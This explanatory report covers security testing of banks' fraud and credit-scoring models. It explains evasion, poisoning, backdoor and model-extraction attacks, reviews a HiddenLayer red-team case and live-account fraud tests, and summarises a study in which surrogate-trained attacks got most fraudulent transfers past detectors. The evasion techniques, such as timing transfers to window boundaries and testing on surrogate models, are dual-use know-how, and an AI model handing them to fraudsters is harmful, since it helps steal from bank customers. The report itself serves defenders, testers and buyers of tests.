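# Security testing of financial firms' machine-learning models: evasion, poisoning and model theft

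## The models, the attacks and the tests

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose decision rules come from training on past records rather than from a programmer. Banks, lenders and payment companies use these models to stop fraudulent payments, estimate whether borrowers will repay and check the identity of people who open accounts. In each case, someone can gain money when the model makes a mistake. A security test measures how easily that person can fool, corrupt or copy the model.

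According to the European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92% of EU banks deploy AI and the other 8% are testing or discussing it. That count covers drafting meeting minutes as well as credit scoring, so it is a poor guide to how many banks use models to assess payments or loans.

Figures from the European Central Bank (ECB) allow a rougher but narrower estimate. In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 of the large banks it supervises. Ten of them used AI for fraud detection, about 26% of the supervised banks with such a system in production, according to *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Ten used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of the supervised banks with that kind of system in production. This implies about 38 banks with fraud models and 15 with credit models. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues,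 2025) counts 110 large banks in the 2024 data and describes both uses as growing. If the two counts describe the same year, about a third of these banks used AI for fraud detection and about one in seven for credit scoring. The credit figure may be too low, because it is unclear whether logistic regression, an older statistical method, counts as AI under EU law.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, published their fourth survey of AI in finance as the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% reported using AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though both the respondents and the questions changed between the surveys, according to *AI In Financial Services* (2026), an article in the legal directory Legal 500. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that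 firms rated as highly material, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A firm that buys a model knows less about how it was trained, which matters for some of the attacks below.

### One card payment, from request to retraining

In an invented example, a thief with stolen card details tries to pay 480 euros to an online electronics shop at 02:14. The card's bank receives a request with a few raw fields, namely the card number, amount, time and recipient. These fields alone are weak evidence of fraud, because many honest people buy electronics at night. The bank's software therefore uses the card's history to compute further inputs, called features. This payment is eight times the card's average of 60 euros, its third within an hour and its first to this shop.

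The model turns these features into a score. Among the 13 workshop banks, Singh and colleagues found mainly models built from decision trees, for fraud and for credit alike, with neural networks appearing mostly in fraud detection. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features (is the amount more than five times the average?) that ends in a number. A gradient-boosted model, one common form of tree ensemble, adds up the numbers from many trees into a total *s* and converts the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

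*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose the total for the thief's payment is 1.4, which gives a score of about 0.80. This is above the bank's threshold, here 0.70, so the bank stops the payment. Setting the threshold is a business decision, because a lower one catches more fraud but also turns away more honest customers. The ECB reports that the workshop banks run their fraud models in real time and that human investigators follow up on the alerts the models raise.

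In the weeks after the decision, the bank labels each payment. It marks a payment as fraud if a cardholder complains or an investigator finds fraud, and usually counts an undisputed payment as legitimate. It then trains the next version of its model on the labelled records. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment, so the model's rules stay fixed until the next release.

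### Where the attacks strike

The standard classification comes from voluntary guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems, which classify or score, from generative ones, which produce text or images. Fraud and credit models are predictive. The guidance sorts attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge.

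In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The thief in the example could wait until two in the afternoon and spend 180 euros. The ratio to the average falls from eight to three, different branches of the trees apply, and the total drops to, say, 0.6. The score is now about 0.65, under the threshold, and the bank approves the payment. The thief gave up 300 euros to get this approval, so the share of attacks that succeed can be a poor measure of the money lost.

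Poisoning happens earlier in the cycle, during labelling and retraining. The attacker gets chosen records into the data from which the next model learns. Suppose a fraud ring sets up a shop and sends it hundreds of small payments from accounts it controls. Nobody complains, the bank labels the payments legitimate, and the retrained model scores payments to that shop as safe. Vassilev and colleagues call this a clean-label attack, because the attacker supplies the records but someone else labels them. In a label-flipping attack the labels are also wrong, for instance because ring members report their own genuine payments as fraud.

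A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. For example, a fraud model with a backdoor might work normally except that it always passes payments whose amount ends in 37 cents. An attacker can plant a backdoor with poisoned training records or by tampering with the training code. Tampering is more plausible when an outside supplier trains the model.

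In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model, records the replies and uses them to build a working copy. A rival could submit thousands of made-up loan applications to an online lender and fit its own model to the approvals and refusals. According to Vassilev and colleagues, exact recovery is impossible, and even a functionally equivalent copy would in theory take too much computation. But a copy is useful to a fraudster if it agrees with the original on most of the payments the fraudster plans to send. Vassilev and colleagues also note that extraction is often a step towards another attack.

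| Attack | Stage | Objective in NIST's scheme | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity violation: a wrong answer in the attacker's favour | Alter the inputs that the model receives |
| Poisoning | Training | Integrity violation, or availability breakdown if the whole model degrades | Insert or alter training records |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Integrity violation | Control training records or code, and later send inputs with the trigger |
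| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy compromise, a term that here includes the secrecy of the model | Query the model and see its answers |

These attacks have happened outside laboratories, though few cases are documented. ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a poisoning attack, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Google's spam filter in their favour. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the real poisoning cases relied on models that their owners kept updating with new data. The ban on self-learning at the 13 banks prevents the fastest form of poisoning, but a slower form remains possible because periodic retraining still uses records generated by customers, some of whom may be dishonest.

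### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model: its structure, parameters and training data. In a bank, this could be an employee who has stolen the model file. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs, such as a thief who sees "approved" or "declined". A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. One example is a former fraud analyst who has no access to the current model but remembers which features the bank computes and has similar transaction data. Vassilev and colleagues name finance among the fields where knowing the features matters, since much of the work of computing them happens before the model runs.

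Black-box attackers learn more from some systems than from others. If a system returns a score, an attacker can change one input at a time and see whether the score moves the right way. A cardholder normally learns only whether a payment was approved, so the attacker must find the boundary between approval and refusal by trial and error, which takes more queries. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. A researcher with a free interface can easily make that many, but someone with a single stolen card can make only a handful of odd payments before the bank cancels it.

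Fraudsters can get round this limit by practising on a surrogate model, which they train to predict how the target will answer. With leaked transaction records, a ring could train its own fraud detector, try out thousands of payments on it and send the bank only the ones that pass. The attack works if it transfers, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Transfer is common enough for attackers to rely on because models trained for the same task tend to draw partly overlapping boundaries between the classes. How well it works depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. A bank can make attacks harder by hiding its model and limiting queries, but an attacker with good enough data may never need to probe the real system.

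A white-box attacker is the worst case, and a model that withstands one should withstand weaker attackers using the same kinds of change. But few real criminals resemble a white-box attacker. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. A bank could reasonably decide to test crude changes like these first, and treat white-box results as an upper bound on how badly its model could fail.

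### Which changes are possible

Most early research on evasion dealt with photographs, where an attacker can alter any pixel by any small amount. Attackers have much less freedom with financial records. The inputs they can change, such as the amount or timing of a payment, are called mutable features. A card thief cannot change the card's past average payment, and a loan applicant cannot rewrite the entries at a credit bureau. Changing one field also affects others. A thief cannot directly set the ratio of a payment to the past average, but lowering the payment lowers the ratio.

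A domain constraint is a rule that any genuine record must satisfy. For a loan with equal monthly instalments, the instalment *M* follows from the amount *P*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *n*:

*M* = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

For a loan of 10,000 euros over 36 months at 0.5% a month, the monthly instalment is 304.22 euros. A computer search for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval might lower the instalment to 250 euros and keep the other three numbers the same. The search would then have found a weakness in the model that no applicant could use, because no real application contains those four numbers together.

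A valid adversarial example changes only mutable features, meets every domain constraint and still produces the output the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network-security models in which attacks borrowed from image research could not be applied directly because they produced infeasible examples. A success rate that counts such examples overstates the danger. Constraints shrink the set of records an attacker can search, but they are not a defence in themselves, and a tester has to test each model to find out whether the smaller set still contains a successful attack.

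The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the firm generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and retrains the model on them. In the running example, the bank would add the 180-euro afternoon payment to its training data, labelled as fraud. The retrained model is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary records, so a card issuer would miss more fraud or turn away more honest customers. Training also takes a lot of computing power because the firm has to generate attacks repeatedly.

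A firm should not judge such a defence by replaying the attacks used to build it. Two researchers got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team broke 13 published defences, in both cases after the defences' inventors had reported success. The second team used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and Vassilev and colleagues hold that any new defence needs testing of this kind.

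### Three kinds of testing

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open project on software security, distinguishes AI security testing from conventional penetration testing and validation of a model's performance. Financial firms already use the latter two, but neither fully covers evasion, poisoning and model theft.

Penetration testers attack software and networks. At the bank in the example, they might find an unpatched server or a weak password and reach the machine that runs the fraud model. Model validators check whether the model is accurate and sound, but assume no adversary. They might, for instance, run it on past payments that its developers held back from training and count the frauds caught and the false alarms. A tester of model security may leave the servers alone and send payments through the same channel as any customer, designing them to score below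 the fraud threshold. The bank can pass the first two tests and fail this one, because its servers may be secure and the held-back payments reflect the habits of past criminals, who were not adapting to this model.

The boundaries blur in places. A penetration tester who steals the model file goes from being a black-box attacker to a white-box one. The OWASP AI Exchange also gives validation the security task of noticing when poisoning has permanently altered a model's behaviour. This should work when the poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which ordinary performance figures show. It is much less promising against a backdoor or against the ring's one favoured shop, where the model errs on a tiny share of payments and the averages barely change.

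Before a security test begins, the tester needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For the card issuer, the attacker might want to take 5,000 euros within a day, know roughly which features card issuers use, see only approvals and refusals, and hold 50 stolen cards. The threat model determines which attacks are fair and when the tester may stop. It also limits what the issuer can conclude from a pass. If the tester fails to get 5,000 euros out, the issuer has learned something about its defences against an outsider with 50 cards, but almost nothing about its defences against an analyst who left last month with a copy of the model.

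## A paid red-team test of a payment company's fraud model

In a red-team test, hired specialists act as the attacker. HiddenLayer, an American company that sells software and services for protecting AI systems, has published a short case study of one such test on fraud models (HiddenLayer, 2024). The unnamed client is a global financial services company with over 50 million users and more than 5 billion transactions a year.

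The client wanted to reduce its fraud losses without inconveniencing honest customers. HiddenLayer's first aim was to find features that an attacker could influence to push a payment's classification towards legitimate. It also aimed to get payments that the models had classified as fraudulent reclassified as legitimate by changing as few features as possible. The client received a prioritised list of exploits, meaning ways to get fraud past the models.

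*A Guide to AI Red Teaming* (Pearcy, 2024), published twelve days before the case study, describes a HiddenLayer test of a financial institution's fraud model, probably the same test. The testers found several ways to evade the model, then identified the adversarial examples with the fewest changed features, which gave the client's data scientists guidance for retraining.

### Searching for the fewest changes

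Write *x* for the features of a payment that the model stops, *f* for the model's score and *t* for the threshold. The tester looks for an altered payment *x′* that solves this problem:

minimise the number of features in which *x′* differs from *x*, subject to *f*(*x′*) < *t*

HiddenLayer has not published its search method. The simplest method tries each change alone, then each pair, and stops at the first success. The example payment of 480 euros on a stolen card at 02:14 has a total of 1.4 and a score of 0.80, above the threshold of 0.70. Suppose that cutting the amount to 180 euros lowers the total to 0.9 and the score to 0.71, and that waiting until the afternoon lowers them to 1.1 and 0.75. Neither change is enough alone, but together they lower the total to 0.6 and the score to 0.65, so the payment passes.

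The thief makes two decisions in this exploit, but they alter at least three of the model's inputs, because changing the amount also changes its ratio to the card's average. A tester who counts inputs would rank the exploit behind one that alters only the ratio, even though no thief can do that. Counting inputs also leaves out the 300 euros that the thief gave up. A short list of changed features is therefore a better guide to where a model relies too heavily on one or two inputs than to which frauds would be profitable. It is useful for retraining, the purpose Pearcy describes, but less useful for estimating losses.

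The search also grows quickly as the tester changes more features at once. With ten mutable features and 20 candidate values for each, there are 200 ways to change one feature, 18,000 ways to change two and 960,000 ways to change three. A tester with a copy of the model can score all of them on an ordinary computer, but one who has to send real card payments would draw attention before finishing the first 200.

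### From the scope to the first attacks

HiddenLayer published its aims and some information about the outcome, but little about the testing itself. The table combines HiddenLayer's case study with Pearcy's account.

| Step | What HiddenLayer disclosed | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and inventory | Models that detect and stop payment fraud | Number and type of models, surrounding systems |
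| Threat model | Goal: commit fraud without triggering detection | Attacker's knowledge, access and budget |
| Access level | Nothing | White-box, grey-box or black-box |
| Permission and data handling | Nothing | Rules for the test, treatment of customer records |
| Tools | Nothing about this job | Attack software, domain constraints |
| Attack runs | Several bypasses, with examples that changed few features | Number of attempts, success rate, money at stake in each |
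| Severity and report | A prioritised list of exploits | How HiddenLayer ranked them |
| Repair | Monitoring of inputs and outputs, guidance for retraining | Cost and effect of either |
| Retest | Nothing | Whether one took place |

Other testers' service descriptions show how a paid test usually runs. Most describe tests of language models, such as the one behind a bank's chatbot. The attacks in those tests are of little use against a fraud model, but the order of work should still apply.

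The tester and the client first agree on the target. Bishop Fox's *AI & LLM Security Testing* describes meeting the client's staff to settle goals and concerns, and collecting credentials and architecture diagrams. Kroll's *AI Security Testing Services* describes a survey in which clients give details of the model, its training data and the components around it, so that consultants can assess parts they cannot reach from outside. For a card issuer, the list of components should include the code that computes the features, any fixed rules that run beside the model, and the route by which investigators' labels return to the training data. A tester who receives the model without the feature code may report exploits that no real payment could produce.

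The tester then writes the threat model. IOActive's *AI/ML Security Services* describes tracing an attacker's possible paths through a system and matching them to techniques in the style of ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE. The agreed goal also determines the kind of test. Pearcy distinguishes a vulnerability assessment, which lists weaknesses without exploiting them, from a penetration test, which exploits them within a scope that the client sets. He defines a red-team test more broadly, as one that measures how far the attackers get before the client's security staff notice. The fraud-model job looks more like a penetration test by these definitions, since neither account reports whether anyone at the client noticed the attacks.

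The client decides in the contract how much access the tester gets. HiddenLayer's *The Tactics and Techniques of Adversarial ML* describes access on the usual scale from white-box to black-box, and IOActive offers white-box analysis of language models "where access allows". Giving the tester inside information partly makes up for a shortage of time. A criminal ring can take months, but a tester on a ten-day contract who spends six days working out which features matter has four left for attacks. A client might still want a black-box test because it looks more realistic.

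The choice between black-box and white-box testing also affects what the client can conclude. If a black-box tester fails, the model may be strong or the contract may have been too short. A white-box tester's success shows that a weakness exists, but not how likely an outsider is to find it. A client with enough money could pay for a few days of black-box testing first and then give the tester the model. HiddenLayer's search for vulnerable features would have been much easier with a copy of the model, but that doesn't prove it had one.

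The tester needs written permission before any attack, because sending the same payments without it would be attempted fraud. Bishop Fox agrees on rules of engagement with the client at the start. The testers publish much less about how they handle customers' payment records, which a white-box test is likely to require. A bank can reduce the exposure of these records by removing card numbers and having the testers work on the bank's own machines. The records would still not be anonymous, since a long payment history can identify a person.

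### Tools and attack runs

According to its services page, HiddenLayer's training course covers several free attack tools, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Counterfit and Foolbox. *Securing Your AI System with HiddenLayer* (Sestito, 2024) states that the company combines published techniques with custom attack tools for client work. The custom tools probably matter a great deal for fraud models. Many well-known attacks come from image research and follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input moves the score fastest. A tree ensemble's score moves in steps, so a tiny change usually does nothing and there is no useful gradient to follow. Some attacks need no gradient, but they may still treat the amount and the ratio as independent numbers unless the tester adds domain constraints.

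Researchers have raised a similar objection. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that adversarial techniques have succeeded on images but are difficult to apply to fraud detection. Daniele Lunghi goes further and concludes, using credit-card fraud as the test case, that penetration testing with existing adversarial attacks is not viable. This is a serious problem for a tester who runs a standard toolbox on a bank's model, but less so for one who writes attacks around the bank's own features and constraints. A buyer cannot tell from HiddenLayer's account which kind of test the client received, and should ask any tester which kind they offer.

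During the fieldwork, Bishop Fox reviews the test plan once about 10% of the work is complete, then sends weekly status reports. IOActive keeps structured logs, writes scripts to replay each attack and sets clear pass/fail criteria. Pearcy (2025), in *AI Red Teaming Best Practices*, recommends a playbook that links each objective to specific techniques, so that results do not depend too much on who runs the test.

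A fraud test also needs to measure what fraction of attacks succeed. The tester could randomly sample 1,000 payments that the model stopped, attack each with the same attack budget and count the valid adversarial examples that pass. If the tester reports only the twelve most striking successes, the client learns that the model has weaknesses but not whether they affect one in a hundred stopped payments or nearly all of them.

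### Severity, repair and retest

Testers rank their findings so the client knows what to fix first. Praetorian rates findings from its generative AI tests under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public method for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, according to its *AI Red Teaming* (2026). According to Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety*, each of the firm's findings comes with a severity, a difficulty and an exploit scenario.

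Expected loss is probably a better basis than success rate for ranking exploits against a fraud model. Suppose one exploit succeeds in 90% of attempts and yields 20 euros each time, while another succeeds in 10% and yields 2,000 euros. The first costs the bank an average of 18 euros per attempt and the second 200, but a ranking by success rate would put the first on top. The order could change again if the second exploit needs a card with a long clean history, because such cards are harder to steal in bulk.

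The report normally has a summary for executives and a technical part for the people who will fix the problems. Praetorian adds proof that each exploit works and instructions for reproducing it. Pearcy advises testers to give the client the inputs, the responses and any tools they built, so that it can repeat the attacks after changing its defences. He also thinks every test should come with a recommendation for preventing the attack.

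The bank can repair an evasion weakness by retraining the model on the adversarial examples, dropping a feature that is too easy to manipulate, adding a fixed rule or watching the traffic for signs of an attack. Each repair has a drawback. Dropping a feature, for instance, also removes whatever help it gave in catching ordinary criminals.

Bishop Fox offers an optional retest and a letter of attestation that the client can show to regulators and partners. Trail of Bits includes a retest of the fixes in every engagement, and IOActive repeats its tests with the same scripts. Repeating the old attacks is a fair way to check that an engineer has fixed a particular bug, but it is too easy a test for a retrained model, which has already learned from those examples. The client also needs a fresh search for attacks on the new model, for the same reason that Vassilev and colleagues want adaptive attacks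 against any new defence. An attestation letter is much stronger evidence if it rests on a fresh search, so a regulator who receives one should ask whether it does.

### Time and price

None of these firms' public price lists covers a test of a fraud model. Sellers in the British government's online catalogue for public bodies must publish their rates, which give some idea of what similar work costs. Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* costs £950 to £1,250 a day. Another supplier's rate card, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, compared with £1,200 for a conventional penetration test. Advai charges £30,000 a month per licence for its testing service, but its listed automated stress tests cover images, scanned text and language rather than transaction records.

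Praetorian quotes two to four weeks for its basic test of generative AI, four to eight for a more complex one and eight to twelve for a full red-team operation. Two full-time testers at £1,600 a day each would cost £32,000 for two weeks and £192,000 for twelve. These estimates combine Praetorian's durations with another firm's rates, and a bank may negotiate quite different terms. Trail of Bits lists only two public AI assessments, of four and two person-weeks, and neither concerned a fraud model.

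HiddenLayer did not publish the price or duration of its test of the fraud model, though it reported that the client liked its flexible pricing. Protect AI, a competitor, has offered twelve months of red teaming on Amazon's software marketplace for one dollar, but that figure is evidently a placeholder for a negotiated price.

### Real money through live accounts

Neovera, an American security and cloud-services company, sells a test of a bank's fraud defences that does not single out the model. According to Neovera's *Fraud Red Team*, its testers control and fund real accounts at the bank and try to move real money past those defences. The bank's fraud, legal and risk teams agree to the plan in advance, including the conditions for stopping the test and the people to call if something goes wrong. Call-centre staff may or may not be told, depending on whether the bank wants to check its controls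 or its response.

According to the datasheet for Neovera's *Fraud Red Team*, the testers use both new accounts and "seasoned" ones, which they leave to mature before an attack. They work through websites, apps, cash machines, branches and phone lines, and can probe for the upper limits on transfers. A narrow test takes at least 90 days, and most clients go on to programmes of a year or more. Neovera also offers comparisons with other banks, but publishes no price.

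A live test measures the whole chain of controls, so its result can differ widely from a test of the model alone. Suppose a fraud model passes 30% of an attacker's crafted transfers, and later checks, such as a confirmation code or a call from an investigator, stop 80% of those. Only 6% of the transfers then go through, but a test of the model alone would give a figure of 30% and overstate the danger. A model test can also understate the danger, because even a strong model does little good if a thief can persuade a call-centre agent to change the phone number on an account and then receives the confirmation codes. Neovera argues that fraudsters prefer to exploit such gaps between controls rather than mount expensive technical attacks. Neovera has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the crude methods used in the few documented attacks.

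Neovera also claims that a test away from the live system is a poor guide to what fraudsters can do, because thresholds, models and people respond differently under live conditions. This is convincing for people and for any threshold that changes with the day's workload. It is less convincing for the model, because a fixed model gives the same features the same score on a test machine as on the live system, provided that the bank copies the feature code too.

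The main weakness of live testing is that it allows few attempts. If a tester makes 20 independent attempts and the bank stops all of them, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 failed attempts the limit falls to about 0.1%, but that many attempts are feasible only against a copy of the model. These limits apply only to attacks like those the tester tried. A bank could sensibly search for weak spots on a copy, then try the best few exploits with real money to see whether anything besides the model stops them.

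Live tests can also contaminate the bank's records. Nobody will dispute the tester's successful transfers, so the bank may label them legitimate and train its next model on them. This would be a small, accidental case of poisoning, because the model would learn to accept the tester's attacks. The fraud team can prevent this by marking the test accounts and removing their transactions before training.

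### Who owns the testers

HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round on 2 September 2026, led by Delta-v Capital, with other investors including Morgan Stanley and Microsoft's venture fund. Its new customers that year included banks, insurers and securities brokers. An older list of its backers includes the venture arm of Capital One, an American bank and card issuer. Having two financial groups as investors could give HiddenLayer better knowledge of how banks work, but it also means that some banks would be hiring a tester in which a competitor holds a stake.

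Neovera acquired its fraud-testing method in June 2025 by buying Greenway Solutions, a North Carolina firm founded in 2004 (Neovera, 2025). The price is undisclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Neovera acquires Greenway Solutions to expand fraud testing capabilities* (2025). PrivSource's *Neovera Acquires Greenway Solutions* (2025) lists a 2023 investment in Neovera by 424 Capital. Soon after the purchase, Neovera hired the man who had led fraud red teaming inside JPMorgan Chase, so at least one very large bank has done this work with its own staff.

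Larger technology companies have bought several specialists in AI security:

- Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large seller of security software, completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* puts the price at $650 million.
- F5, a networking and security company, agreed to buy CalypsoAI, according to Paladin Capital Group, which had invested over $27 million in it.
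- OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find security problems in AI models during development, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

Not every tester belongs to a software company. NCC Group, for example, was a security consultancy listed on the London Stock Exchange when it published *Practical Attacks on ML*. But a bank that buys a test from a company with a security platform can expect the company to offer that platform along with its findings.

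### Weighing HiddenLayer's evidence

HiddenLayer's own account has this problem. The fix in its case study is to monitor the models' inputs and outputs and to flag and block suspected attacks, which a product HiddenLayer sells does. The case study ends with an anonymous customer praising the product. Only Pearcy's account mentions retraining, but it does show that the client received some advice it could follow without buying anything.

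Monitoring has a reasonable chance of catching an attacker who probes the live system with hundreds of slightly different payments, since such a series looks unlike normal shopping. It has a much poorer chance against a ring that practises on a surrogate model and sends the bank one finished payment from each stolen card. HiddenLayer says its product needs no access to the client's data or models and works only from vectorised inputs and outputs, the numbers that go into and come out of the model. That makes it easy to install. But HiddenLayer published no figures for how many of its own testers' exploits the product caught or how many legitimate payments it flagged, so an outsider cannot judge whether it solved the problem the test found.

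The evidence for the benefits is weaker still. In February 2024, more than four months before the case study, Sestito's sales post for HiddenLayer described the benefits of its red teaming in nearly the same words that the case study uses for the impact on this client. HiddenLayer may already have had this client in mind, but in the case study's passage on impact it writes that the client "can channel" its resources towards repairs, which describes a use for a list of exploits. The passage contains no measurement of fraud losses or of the model's resistance before and after the repair.

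HiddenLayer has since claimed, in *Expert Services for the World's Most Advanced AI Systems*, more than 100 engagements and an 80% reduction in critical vulnerabilities across customers' models within six months. It gives no method for the 80% figure. If the company counted only vulnerabilities it had already found, the figure would measure the share that customers had fixed, and a customer could reach 80% while remaining just as vulnerable to new attacks.

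A tester that sells a defence gains from finding problems, especially ones that retraining cannot fully solve. A tester that hopes for repeat business, or writes letters of attestation for regulators, may gain from being lenient. These incentives do not prove that a particular test was biased, but a bank can limit their effect by setting the success criteria before the test and hiring a different firm for the retest. For face checks at account opening, a bank can also use accredited laboratories, which test those products against published standards.

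HiddenLayer would probably cite confidentiality, and much of that defence is fair. A list of vulnerable features would help criminals, and few payment companies would hire a tester who published their weaknesses. This justifies withholding the client's name, the features and the exploits. It is a weaker reason for withholding the access level, the number of attempts, and the success rates before and after the repair. HiddenLayer has already published the client's user and transaction counts, which probably do more to identify the company than a success rate would. The client may well have all these figures in a private report, and may have good reason to be satisfied. Outsiders can conclude only that HiddenLayer found some ways past the models. They have to rely on academic researchers, who have measured evasion rates on anonymised bank data, for evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

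## Fraudulent transfers that passed detectors trained on bank data

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues attacked six fraud detectors built with real online transfers from an unnamed banking group. Their attacker takes over a customer's account through malware or phishing and sends the money to an accomplice's account. They report that 60% to 100% of the attacker's transfers got past the detectors, depending mainly on which detector the bank used.

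### Raw transfers and aggregated features

As with card payments, the bank combines each raw transfer with the customer's earlier ones, and the detector scores the combined record. That record contains counts, totals and averages over periods from one hour to 30 days. An attack borrowed from image research alters the combined record directly, but the attacker still needs a raw transfer that would produce the altered record, and often none exists.

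Suppose a customer has made four transfers in the past 30 days, totalling 1,000 euros. A thief adds one of 2,500 euros, so the count is now five, the total 3,500 and the average 700. An attack designed for images might find that changing only the average, to 300, would get the record past the detector. But five transfers totalling 3,500 euros cannot average 300. The thief could reach that average by stealing 500 euros instead of 2,500. Adding seven transfers of one cent would also bring the average below 300, but it would raise the count from five to twelve, which may itself look suspicious.

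Carminati and colleagues also tested attacks by a hypothetical insider who could write combined records directly into the bank's system. With two image-style methods, more than 98% of the records passed the neural network they targeted; with a third method, 12% did. When the researchers tested the same records on a random forest trained on the same data, at most 16.1% passed.

Some newer work still doesn't address this problem. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cut the share of card frauds that a logistic regression caught from 92% to 56% by shifting every input by 2.2 units. Most of the inputs in the public dataset they used are principal components, which are mathematical blends of the original fields, and a cardholder can't enter these blends into a payment form.

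### Practising on a surrogate

Carminati and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from transfers that a customer could submit. The attacker first trains a surrogate model on an old set of bank transfers. He then obtains a month of the victim's history, from the banking app after stealing the login or through malware on the victim's device. For customers with more than five transfers a month, that history contained 18 transfers on average.

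The attacker controls only the amount and time of each transfer. Most totals change only when a past transfer enters or leaves a time window, so the attacker tries the moments just after each past transfer and just after it leaves a window of one hour, one day, seven days or 30 days. A transfer made at noon on Monday, for example, drops out of the one-day total at noon on Tuesday. With 18 past transfers, the attacker has at most 90 moments to try, instead of every second of the month.

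For each candidate transfer, the attacker computes the combined record from the victim's history and runs the surrogate on it. He sends only the transfers that the surrogate doesn't label as fraud. The researchers acknowledge that the hardest part is probably getting the old dataset, because banks guard their records closely.

### Six detectors and three theft plans

The older of the two datasets has 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers, from January 2012 to August 2013. The newer one has 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers, from October 2014 to February 2015. Both contain only legitimate transfers, so the researchers worked with bank staff to create synthetic frauds and added enough to make up about 1% of the records.

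The six detectors were trained on the first four months of the newer dataset and tested against the attacks in February. Four were standard models: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression. The fifth, the active-learning detector, combined a search for unusual transfers with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback. The sixth, BankSealer, which the partner bank was using, ranked transfers by comparing them with profiles of customers' habits.

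Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, which is roughly what the researchers thought a bank's staff could inspect. Such limits are normal in practice. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a production system at Amazon that chooses which orders to send to investigators, who can review only a limited number. In the Milan study, the planned frauds also came to about 1% of transfers, so a detector could catch them all only if it raised almost no false alarms. Where only 0.1% of transfers are fraudulent, a bank that can inspect 1% has ten alerts per fraud and may catch a larger share.

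The attacker followed one of three plans, each with 1,600 transfers in total:

- The small-transfer plan takes 20 transfers of 2,500 euros from each of 80 victims.
- The medium-transfer plan takes 10 transfers of 10,000 euros from each of 160 victims.
- The large-transfer plan takes 5 transfers of 15,000 euros from each of 320 victims.

The researchers tested each plan at four levels of attacker knowledge. The black-box attacker has the older dataset and a month of each victim's history, but knows nothing about the detector. A better-informed attacker has the bank's training data. The grey-box attacker has only the older data but knows how the bank computes its features, and the white-box attacker has a copy of the detector. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results.

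### How much got through

The table shows the black-box results for the small-, medium- and large-transfer plans, in that order. The second column shows how many of the ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed before any attack.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attacker's transfers missed | Victims whose attack the bank detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% |
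| Neural network | 13.3% | 85%, 89%, 88% | 44%, 27%, 22% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80%, 84%, 87% | 69%, 49%, 26% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100%, 99%, 98% | 0%, 1%, 5% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54%, 71%, 84% | 100%, 83%, 36% |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 95%, 81%, 75% | 6%, 20%, 26% |

The attack raised the miss rate most for the detectors that were good at catching ordinary fraud. The random forest missed about one ordinary fraud in 26 but three in five of the attacker's transfers. Logistic regression already missed more than half of ordinary frauds, so the attack had less room to make it worse. BankSealer missed nearly nine in ten ordinary frauds, and it missed a smaller share of the attacker's transfers under two of the three plans. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated foreign transfers as suspicious, so BankSealer's result is better evidence of poor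 tuning than of weakness against clever attackers. These comparisons are rough because the ordinary frauds varied more in amount and timing than the three plans did.

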